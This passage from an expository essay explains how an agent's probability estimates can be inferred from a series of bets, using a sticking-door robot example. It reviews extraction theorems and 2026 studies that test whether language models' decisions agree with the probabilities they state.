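The guarantee gets worse because an agent that randomises can hide a bad choice among good ones. At k = 6, the better bet wins 58.3% of the time and the worse one 41.7%. A deterministic robot that makes the worse bet succeeds 29% less often than it could, which breaks a limit of 20%. A robot that makes the better bet only 30% of the time, and the worse one otherwise, succeeds in 46.7% of attempts. That is 80% of the best possible, so it stays within the limit even though it usually makes the wrong bet. An observer who sees the robot's usual choice change between 6 and 7 must allow for such errors:

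| What the observer knows about the robot | Range for the door's probability |
|---|---|
| It always makes the better bet | 0.33 to 0.38 |
| It is deterministic, with a failure rate of at most 0.2 | 0.31 to 0.39 |
| It may randomise, with a failure rate of at most 0.2 | 0.30 to 0.41 |

Cifuentes's bound also requires the failure rate to be below one half. Exactly one of the two bets wins each time, so a robot that flips a fair coin on every question wins half the time. The best robot's win rate is at most 1, so the coin-flipper's failure rate is at most one half. A limit of one half would therefore admit a robot that has no information about the door. A deterministic robot, however, has to choose at k = 20 between a bet that always wins and one that never does, so any failure rate below 1 forces it to choose correctly.

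*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses the frequency of each choice rather than just which choice is more frequent. The estimate adds up the probability of betting "more than k" over all values of k, subtracts ½ and divides by n. The sum is 7 for the robot that always makes the better bet and also for the one that makes each bet as often as it would win, because adding up the chances of more than 0, more than 1, more than 2 openings and so on gives the expected number of openings. The estimate is 0.325 either way, so randomising doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

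Nayebi also requires a low failure rate only on average over the questions, not on each one. The result relies on a simple relation for a single bet:

failure rate = probability of the worse bet × (gap between the two chances of winning ÷ the larger chance)

Choosing at random between two nearly equal bets barely raises the agent's failure rate, while doing so between very unequal bets raises it a lot. A low average failure rate therefore means that the agent seldom makes the worse bet when the difference is large. However, Nayebi's error bound includes a term proportional to the average failure rate, and asking about more trials doesn't reduce that term.

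With a language model, the experimenter has to estimate these frequencies by sampling or read them from the token probabilities. Only the questions near the switch take many samples. If the model makes one bet 95% of the time, a few samples show which bet it makes more often, but telling a 55% rate from an even split takes several hundred.

### Streaks instead of counts

The goals in the door example are complicated because twenty pushes can produce 2²⁰ different sequences, about a million, and each belongs to one of the two bets. Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough. The robot chooses between betting that the door will open r times in a row and betting that it will stay shut s times in a row, so only two sequences can win.

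The chance of winning is p^r if the bet is on r openings in a row, and (1 − p)^s if it is on the door staying shut s times in a row. With p = 0.35, the door stays shut 20 times in a row with probability 0.00018, and opens eight times in a row with probability 0.00023 and nine times with probability 0.00008. A perfect robot therefore prefers to bet on eight openings over 20 pushes with the door staying shut, but prefers the latter to nine openings. Only values of p between 0.346 and 0.365 are consistent with both choices, a range less than half as wide as the one from counting openings in 20 pushes. As n grows, the error shrinks in proportion to log n ÷ n for deterministic agents, whether they are perfect or have a failure rate below one half.

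Streak goals are simple to state, but the precision they offer comes with a practical problem. Whichever of the close bets the robot makes, it will win at most about once in 5,000 attempts. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost never get a reward for these goals, so ordinary training would do little to improve its choices. Verifying its failure rate would also take tens of thousands of attempts. In the counting version, by contrast, one of the two bets always wins at least half the time.

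Richens and colleagues used nearly the same streak goals in their experiments. They created a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents took between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it, built a model from what they observed, and used this model to choose the best action for any goal. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience. The extraction program received only the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

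| Maximum goal depth in the questions | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The extraction still worked reasonably well when the agents did well on average. Longer goals halved the error for agents with 10,000 steps of experience but barely helped for those with 500. An agent with 500 steps has tried each combination of state and action only about five times, so its model is crude. Once the questions are fine enough, most of the remaining error comes from the agent's own model, and asking more questions can't remove it.

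These agents were easy cases because each had an explicit model and planned correctly with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone, but it doesn't test whether a neural network without an explicit model would make choices consistent enough for the procedure to work.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

Longer goals matter because they provide the scale against which we measure the probability. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, but may be useless at longer ones. They prove that no procedure can use this agent's choices to rule out any value between 0 and 1 for any single probability.

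The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. If the door opens with the same probability whether the robot pushes or pulls, a robot that always pushes does as well as possible, whatever that probability is. Even when the actions differ, the robot's choice shows at most which of them works better. If it pushes, the chances of the door opening could be 35% for pushing and 20% for pulling, or 90% and 80%.

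This applies only to goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't. Alice also looks just one step ahead, but her choices reveal her probability because the price of the ticket changes. A series of bets needs something adjustable whose value we already know. Ramsey's method uses money, Neth's uses the number of balls in a fair draw, and Richens and colleagues' uses the number of successes in repeated trials. So a language model that plans nothing beyond its current answer could still reveal its probabilities if we offered it bets with adjustable terms.

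### Competent agents and consistent ones

The theorems assume that the agent is good at the goals in question. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is good at everything. They prove that if a deterministic agent is imperfect and decides only from its current state, then for any limit below 1, its failure rate exceeds that limit on some sufficiently long goal. Richens and colleagues set a maximum goal length, so this doesn't contradict their result. But it undermines the promise that ever longer goals will yield an ever more accurate model, because the agent may stop being competent before the goals are long enough.

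Lu and colleagues solve this by testing one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in n trials. For the door, the better choice switches between r = 6 and r = 7, which places the probability between 7/21 and 8/21, or 0.333 and 0.381. Lu and colleagues certify a transition if the agent's choices fit the true probability. In their experiments, the error on certified transitions fell as the number of trials rose, but the error on the others stayed high.

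For a small failure rate and a goal depth of 100, they report an error bound of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for Richens and colleagues' bound. But with a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of one half, their bound never falls below 3.1 points, while Richens and colleagues' bound keeps shrinking as depth increases and becomes tighter at a depth of about 530.

Certification also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so the method is suited to checking where an agent's knowledge is reliable, not to learning something that only the agent knows. Lu and colleagues show that some outside check is necessary, because for any set of goals at which an agent does badly, they can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks good. A robot that switches between k = 9 and k = 10 on the sticking door makes choices that would be perfect for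 a door that opens half the time. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the robot is wrong about the door or bad at working out the odds.

We may be able to recover an agent's beliefs even when they are wrong. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof also holds if the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model rather than in the real environment. The procedure then recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes. This version still assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it. Someone who wants to know what a tuned model predicts needs this version, because those predictions may be wrong.

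### From robots to language models

Preference tuning doesn't train language models on goals like these. Even a model with a good probability estimate may not be able to work out whether "more than 6 of 20" is a better bet than "at most 6". We could avoid that arithmetic by using Neth's balls. The model would choose between two bets with the same prize, one that wins if the door opens and one that wins if a fair draw from 20 balls produces one of the first k. A model that gives the door a 35% chance of opening should bet on the door when k is 6 (a 30% chance) and on the draw when k is 8 (a 40% chance). Bets of this kind also work for events that happen only once, such as an election.

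The model can answer each question with low entropy, but its answers must also respond to the terms of the bet. Tuning can make a model insensitive to what it is asked. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided models, for example, kept choosing the trained side even when prompted to choose the other. Such a model might give the same answer to every bet in a series, and its choices would then reveal only the preference it learned.

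Inferring a probability from choices also requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose raters dislike overstatement, and tuning has made the robot act as if the penalty for a wrong bet on "more than k" were twice the penalty for a wrong bet on "at most k". It will bet "more than k" only if the chance of winning is above two thirds, so it switches to "at most k" between k = 5 and k = 6. An observer who doesn't know about the extra penalty will conclude that the door opens between 28% and 33% of the time, although the robot's estimate is still 35%.

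Reversing the question can expose such a bias. If we ask the same robot how often the door stays shut, its choice switches between 11 and 12. That implies a 57% to 62% probability of staying shut, or 38% to 43% of opening. This doesn't overlap with the earlier range for opening, so the robot can't be maximising its chance of winning using a single probability. In this example the average of the two estimates is close to 35%, but that depends on the bias being the same in both versions.

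Language models can't directly observe many of the things we ask them about. Cifuentes extends the bound to agents that see only part of their environment, or none of it. The goals still refer to the true states, though, so the result is weaker than it sounds. With no time limit, an agent can achieve these goals by moving at random until it has made enough attempts, and it needs knowledge only for the first choice between the two bets. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, a perfect agent might not need to know the true probabilities. For example, if every state looked the same, we could learn nothing about those probabilities from its choices.

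Even if all this worked, it would recover probabilities of events, not the base model's probabilities of words. For the popular myth with a 2% chance of being true, a perfect predictor of text puts 61% on "Yes", while a well-informed agent betting on whether the myth is true should switch at about 2%. To recover the 61%, we would have to offer bets about the text itself, such as whether the next page will say "Yes". The answers would give the tuned model's estimate of what people write, which could differ from the base model's.

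## Do language models' choices fit one set of probabilities?

We can infer the probability a model assigns to an event from its bets only if one probability explains all of them. Suppose a model accepts a bet that is worth taking only if the probability is above 40%, but refuses another bet on the same event that is worth taking whenever the probability is above 30%. No single probability explains both choices. Four studies from 2026 tested how consistent language models' choices are. Each gave models decisions that depend on the probability of an event, then compared the decisions with a probability the model stated or with its other answers.

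### Does the action add to the report?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) described a patient to a model and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same description and asked whether it could make a diagnosis, and which one it would make if it had to. The model could therefore diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

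The main test compares patients for whom the model stated the same probability. The stated probability is called sufficient if it contains everything about the illness that influenced the model's action. In that case, the action should be unrelated to which of these patients are ill. Suppose a model states 30% for 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill, and diagnoses the illness in 40 of the 100. If 12 of those 40 are ill, the rate is 30% among both the diagnosed patients and the rest, so the action adds no information to the stated probability. If 18 of the 40 are ill, the rate is 45% among the diagnosed patients and 20% among the rest. The actions then carry information that the stated probability leaves out, even though the 30% is perfectly calibrated.

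The test doesn't require knowing what the model is trying to achieve. It allows for any fixed payoffs and for random choice, including the randomness that comes from a KL penalty for moving away from a default policy. But the default has to be the same for every patient. In real preference tuning, the default is the starting model, whose leanings vary with the prompt, so a tuned model could fail the test because of those leanings rather than because it misreports a belief.

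The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 on four illnesses or symptoms, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. They estimated the mutual information between action and outcome at a given stated probability. It was above zero for all 16 combinations of model and task, so every report failed the test. To see how much this mattered, they also predicted the outcome from the stated probability, with and without the action. The table gives the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error.

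| Model | Heart disease | Infant colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 cases. For DeepSeek-R1 on colic, including the action made predictions worse, although the first test had found that the action carried extra information. One possible reason is that each patient appears five times, always with the same outcome and often with the same action and a similar stated probability. These repeats can create a false appearance of a link between action and outcome. The researchers kept each patient's repeats together when they measured prediction error, but they don't describe doing so for the first test. They conclude that the discrepancies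 are small for the strongest models, which is true on average but not for heart disease.

They also recalibrated the stated probabilities, and the reports still failed. This adds little evidence, because relabelling every stated 30% as 20% leaves the same patients grouped together, so it can't change whether the action differs among them.

Noise in the reports could also explain why they fail the test. When the researchers repeated the same question, the stated probability had a standard deviation of about 0.1. Suppose a model's estimate is 20% for some patients and 40% for others, but it sometimes states 30% for both. If it diagnoses only the patients at 40%, its actions reflect a difference between the groups that is missing from those reports. The reports then fail the test even though the same estimate drives both the report and the action.

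Two further tests gave mixed results. As the stated probability rises, a model's choices should move towards the actions that are better if the patient is ill. This clearly happened in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. The probabilities should also be consistent with each other. If 30% of patients have high blood pressure, and the risk of illness is 50% with it and 10% without it, the overall risk has to be 22%. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical model fitted to the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the action tests were not reliably better at this one, so a probability can guide a model's actions even if it is inconsistent with the model's other probabilities.

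### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) allows for noisy reports by treating every answer as an imperfect reading of one hidden number. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of a hidden-role game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each domain had 500 cases, with 16 separate prompts per case. One prompt asked for a probability, two asked the model to pick a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely", and 13 asked for a decision.

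In their model, each case has a hidden belief z between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies around z, and each decision follows

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z, with β > 0

The researchers fit α and β separately for each of the 13 decisions. The model's threshold is the value of z at which it acts half the time, where the log odds of z equal −α ÷ β. A larger β means a sharper switch around that threshold. If β is 4 and the threshold is 20%, the model acts 4% of the time when z is 10% and 90% of the time when z is 30%. Raising the choice probabilities to a power multiplies α and β by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change.

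To test the model, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable language models and much lower for weaker ones. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible relation between z and the answers, didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best language models, the predictions also stayed accurate on types of decision and whole domains that the researchers had left out when fitting the model.

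For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers together. If those answers scored 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would score more than 0.86. For weak models it recovered much less, and the other answers were also less predictive because they were less consistent. These scores depend only on how the cases are ranked, so a model that always stated half the probability it acted on would score just as well. The 90% therefore doesn't show that the stated probabilities have the right scale.

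The thresholds do test the scale. Smolin and Wilder posed each decision in three equivalent ways: as an instruction to act above a given probability, as a pair of penalties for the two possible errors, and as a bet. A bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 20%. The strongest of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra, changed its decision close to the correct threshold in all three versions. Weaker models had different thresholds for different versions, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. An observer who inferred a weaker model's probability from those bets would underestimate it, as Ramsey's rule did for Bob. The instructed thresholds were 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, so the evidence covers only part of the scale.

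Smolin and Wilder also repeated the sufficiency test with the hidden belief in place of the stated one. For highly capable models, the remaining link between decision and outcome was below 5% in relative terms. This is consistent with noisy reports explaining many of the failures in the medical study. However, they had inferred the hidden belief from all 16 answers, including the decision under test, which makes the test easier to pass.

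### Nine thresholds, one switch

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came closest to the series of bets that the extraction theorems describe. They showed each model a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, then described a new case. The correct probability ranged from 2% to 98%. In one conversation they asked for that probability. In nine others they asked the model to label the case positive or negative, with different costs for a false alarm and a miss. The positive label is the better choice when the probability is above

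threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The costs always added up to 10, so costs of 3 and 7 gave a threshold of 30%. The nine questions covered thresholds from 10% to 90%. A consistent model gives the positive label at thresholds up to some point and the negative label at all higher ones. The table shows how often the nine answers fitted this pattern.

| Model | No features | One feature | Three features | Five features |
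|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85.3% | 82.0% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 100% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71.4% | 58.8% | 45.3% | 44.5% |

Random answers would fit the pattern only 2% of the time, because only 10 of the 512 possible sequences fit it. Even Qwen's choices are therefore far from random, but more than half of its series on the harder tables have no single switch point, so they can't be used to infer a probability.

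For the consistent series, Sun and colleagues plotted the switch point against the stated probability. The two were close for the three models at the top of the table and further apart for the others. Sun and colleagues give no average distance, and because the thresholds were 10 points apart, a switch only places the probability within a 10-point range. A more exact measure compares GPT-5.5's decisions with the probability it had stated in a separate conversation. Its decisions were the best ones given that probability in 98.4% of cases with medium reasoning and 87.0% without reasoning.

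The mismatches could come from either the stated probability or the decision rule. To find out which, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 its own earlier number, without the table, and asked only for the decision. With reasoning, agreement rose to 100%, so the few earlier mismatches probably came from slightly different estimates in different conversations. Without reasoning, agreement was still 87.7%, so the model seems to have had trouble working out which choice the number implied.

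Some models' stated probabilities are clearly more accurate than the probabilities one would infer from their choices. Sun and colleagues split each model's losses into a part caused by inaccurate stated probabilities and a part caused by choices that don't follow from them. On the tables with three features, Qwen 3.6 lost 0.017 through its stated probabilities and 0.131 through its choices, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss.

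The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding either accurate probabilities or good decisions. On a weather task, the reward for decisions cut the total loss by 0.184, but cut the part caused by the stated probabilities by only 0.020. It also made the decisions agree with the stated probabilities 12 percentage points less often. The reward for accurate probabilities cut the loss from the stated probabilities by 0.125, but the total by only 0.024. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for decisions may learn a shortcut that bypasses the probability. Training Llama 3.1 8B also tended to improve the rewarded skill without a matching gain in the other. In small models, at least, stated probabilities and choices can come from different sources, and rewards can make them agree less often.

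### One decision in eight settings

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence and the odds fixed and changed the story around them. One case describes a student with a poor academic record. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so a model should choose support if the probability of dropping out is above 9.1%. The problem has eight versions in all, including an insurance policy, a bet, a contract, and a choice between a flat fee and one that depends on the outcome. The researchers used 200 cases from 20 datasets and five pairs of costs.

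The researchers tested six small models, three from Google's Gemma 4 series and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series. They first asked for each probability five times, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. Then they presented the decision and asked the model to write a probability followed by a choice. This procedure shows whether the stakes changed the stated probability and whether the choice followed from it. A wrong choice alone would not show whether the error lay in the probability or the choice.

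Both errors were common. When the models had to answer without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just written. Choosing by coin toss would contradict it half the time. Mentioning the costs also shifted the stated probability by 16 to 24 percentage points more than sampling noise would explain. When the models were asked to reason first, the share of contradictory choices fell to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but it was still 15% to 50% for the other three.

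The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples that paired each model's earlier average probability with the choice it implies. After training on short answers, the shift in stated probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points. After training on worked reasoning, the three models that were already fairly consistent contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases on the kinds of story used in training. When the researchers left a whole class of stories out of training, models trained on short answers still made 16% to 43% of their choices on those stories against their stated probability. Three models trained on worked reasoning did worse on the left-out stories than they had before training, when a prompt asked them to reason.

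This training takes its targets from the model's own earlier answers rather than from the true outcomes, so it creates the link between probability and choice but not the probabilities themselves. After training, a series of bets shows what number the model would state, but only because the researchers taught it to bet that way, so the bets can no longer serve as an independent check. Suppose a base model predicts 60%, and preference tuning has led the model to state 90%. Fine-tuning on its own reports would teach it to bet at 90% as well, and its words and bets would then agree on a number that the base model never predicted.

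Even the stability of the stated probabilities may come partly from training. The remaining shift was two to three times as large on subjects absent from training as on familiar ones. The models may have learned which numbers are typical for each subject. Researchers could test whether the training reveals an existing belief by recording a model's bets before training. They could then take the cases where those bets disagreed with the stated probability and check whether the trained model's switch points match the bets.

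### A belief, a calculation or a habit

A model could choose consistently without having a probability before the question is asked, by working out an estimate each time and comparing it with the terms of the bet. Sun and colleagues' tables contain everything needed for such a calculation, and Smolin and Wilder always prompted the model to give its reasoning first.

Smolin and Wilder's follow-up shows that a model's reasoning changes its estimate. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict the answers that followed another, though usually less well, so the estimates also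 have a common source in the model's weights or in the description of the case.

A model's bets can still provide a forecast if it calculates the probability afresh, because a series of bets recovers whatever the calculation produces. But the bets are then less useful as a check on what the model says. If the model writes "about 30%" in its reasoning and then refuses a bet worth taking only above 40%, the refusal gives the same information as the written number but less precisely, and carries any bias that tuning has introduced. A series of bets can also look inconsistent because the model made a new estimate for each one. If its estimates range from 25% to 35%, it will sometimes accept a bet worth taking only above 30% and sometimes refuse it.

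Copying is easier to rule out, because in the medical study and in Sun and colleagues' main test, the model gave its probability and its decision in separate conversations and couldn't repeat a number it had already written. Smolin and Wilder also used separate prompts. In the study of eight settings, the probability appears just before the choice, so agreement between them shows only that the model can apply that number. The disagreements in that study are more informative because they occurred even with the number available to the model.

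Models may also favour an option because of where it appears. All four studies kept the options in a fixed order, and Smolin and Wilder always listed the decision to act as option A. A constant preference for A would lower the threshold for acting, though it can't explain why a model acts in some cases and not in others. The threshold shifts more when the model responds less strongly to the probability, which means a lower β in Smolin and Wilder's formula. Adding 1 to the log odds of choosing A lowers a 20% threshold to 16% if β is 4, and to 8% if β is 1.

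Such habits do occur. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that moving the options changed whether one model answered or abstained on 7.8% of questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that position matters most when two options are almost equally good, as they are near a switch point. Averaging over both orders doesn't fully solve this, because a model that always picks the first option then appears perfectly indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) discusses this problem. It is safer to run the whole series once in each order and compare the two switch points.

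A switch point also gives the wrong probability if the model doesn't adopt the payoffs in the prompt. Sun and colleagues cite *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) as finding that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of using the ones a user specifies.

### Whose probabilities are they?

None of the four studies compares a tuned model with its own base model. The medical study and Smolin and Wilder's test only post-trained models. The other two compare models before and after extra training, but their "base" models, six small models and Llama 3.1 8B, were already instruction-tuned. The studies therefore show that some tuned models act as if they had one probability for an event, but not whether the base model would have given the same probability.

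Two other papers include base models, but neither tests whether a model's choices fit one set of probabilities. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its analysis on the base versions of 12 instruction-tuned models. The base models' probabilities come close to obeying the rules of probability, though slightly less closely than the tuned models' do. This suggests that tuning is not what makes a model's probabilities coherent. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) compares base and tuned models on the St Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff for which most people would pay very little. It measures how much the models would pay, which depends on their attitude to risk as well as on their probabilities.

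The missing experiment would offer the same bets to the base and tuned versions of an open-weight model, with worked examples in the prompt so that the base model can follow the format. The bets should be on events for which the base model is well calibrated, as in a test of stated probabilities. If the tuned model switches at 30% wherever the base model predicts 30%, its choices preserve the base model's predictions. If it switches just as cleanly at 50% for those events, its choices are consistent, but they express a probability it acquired during tuning.
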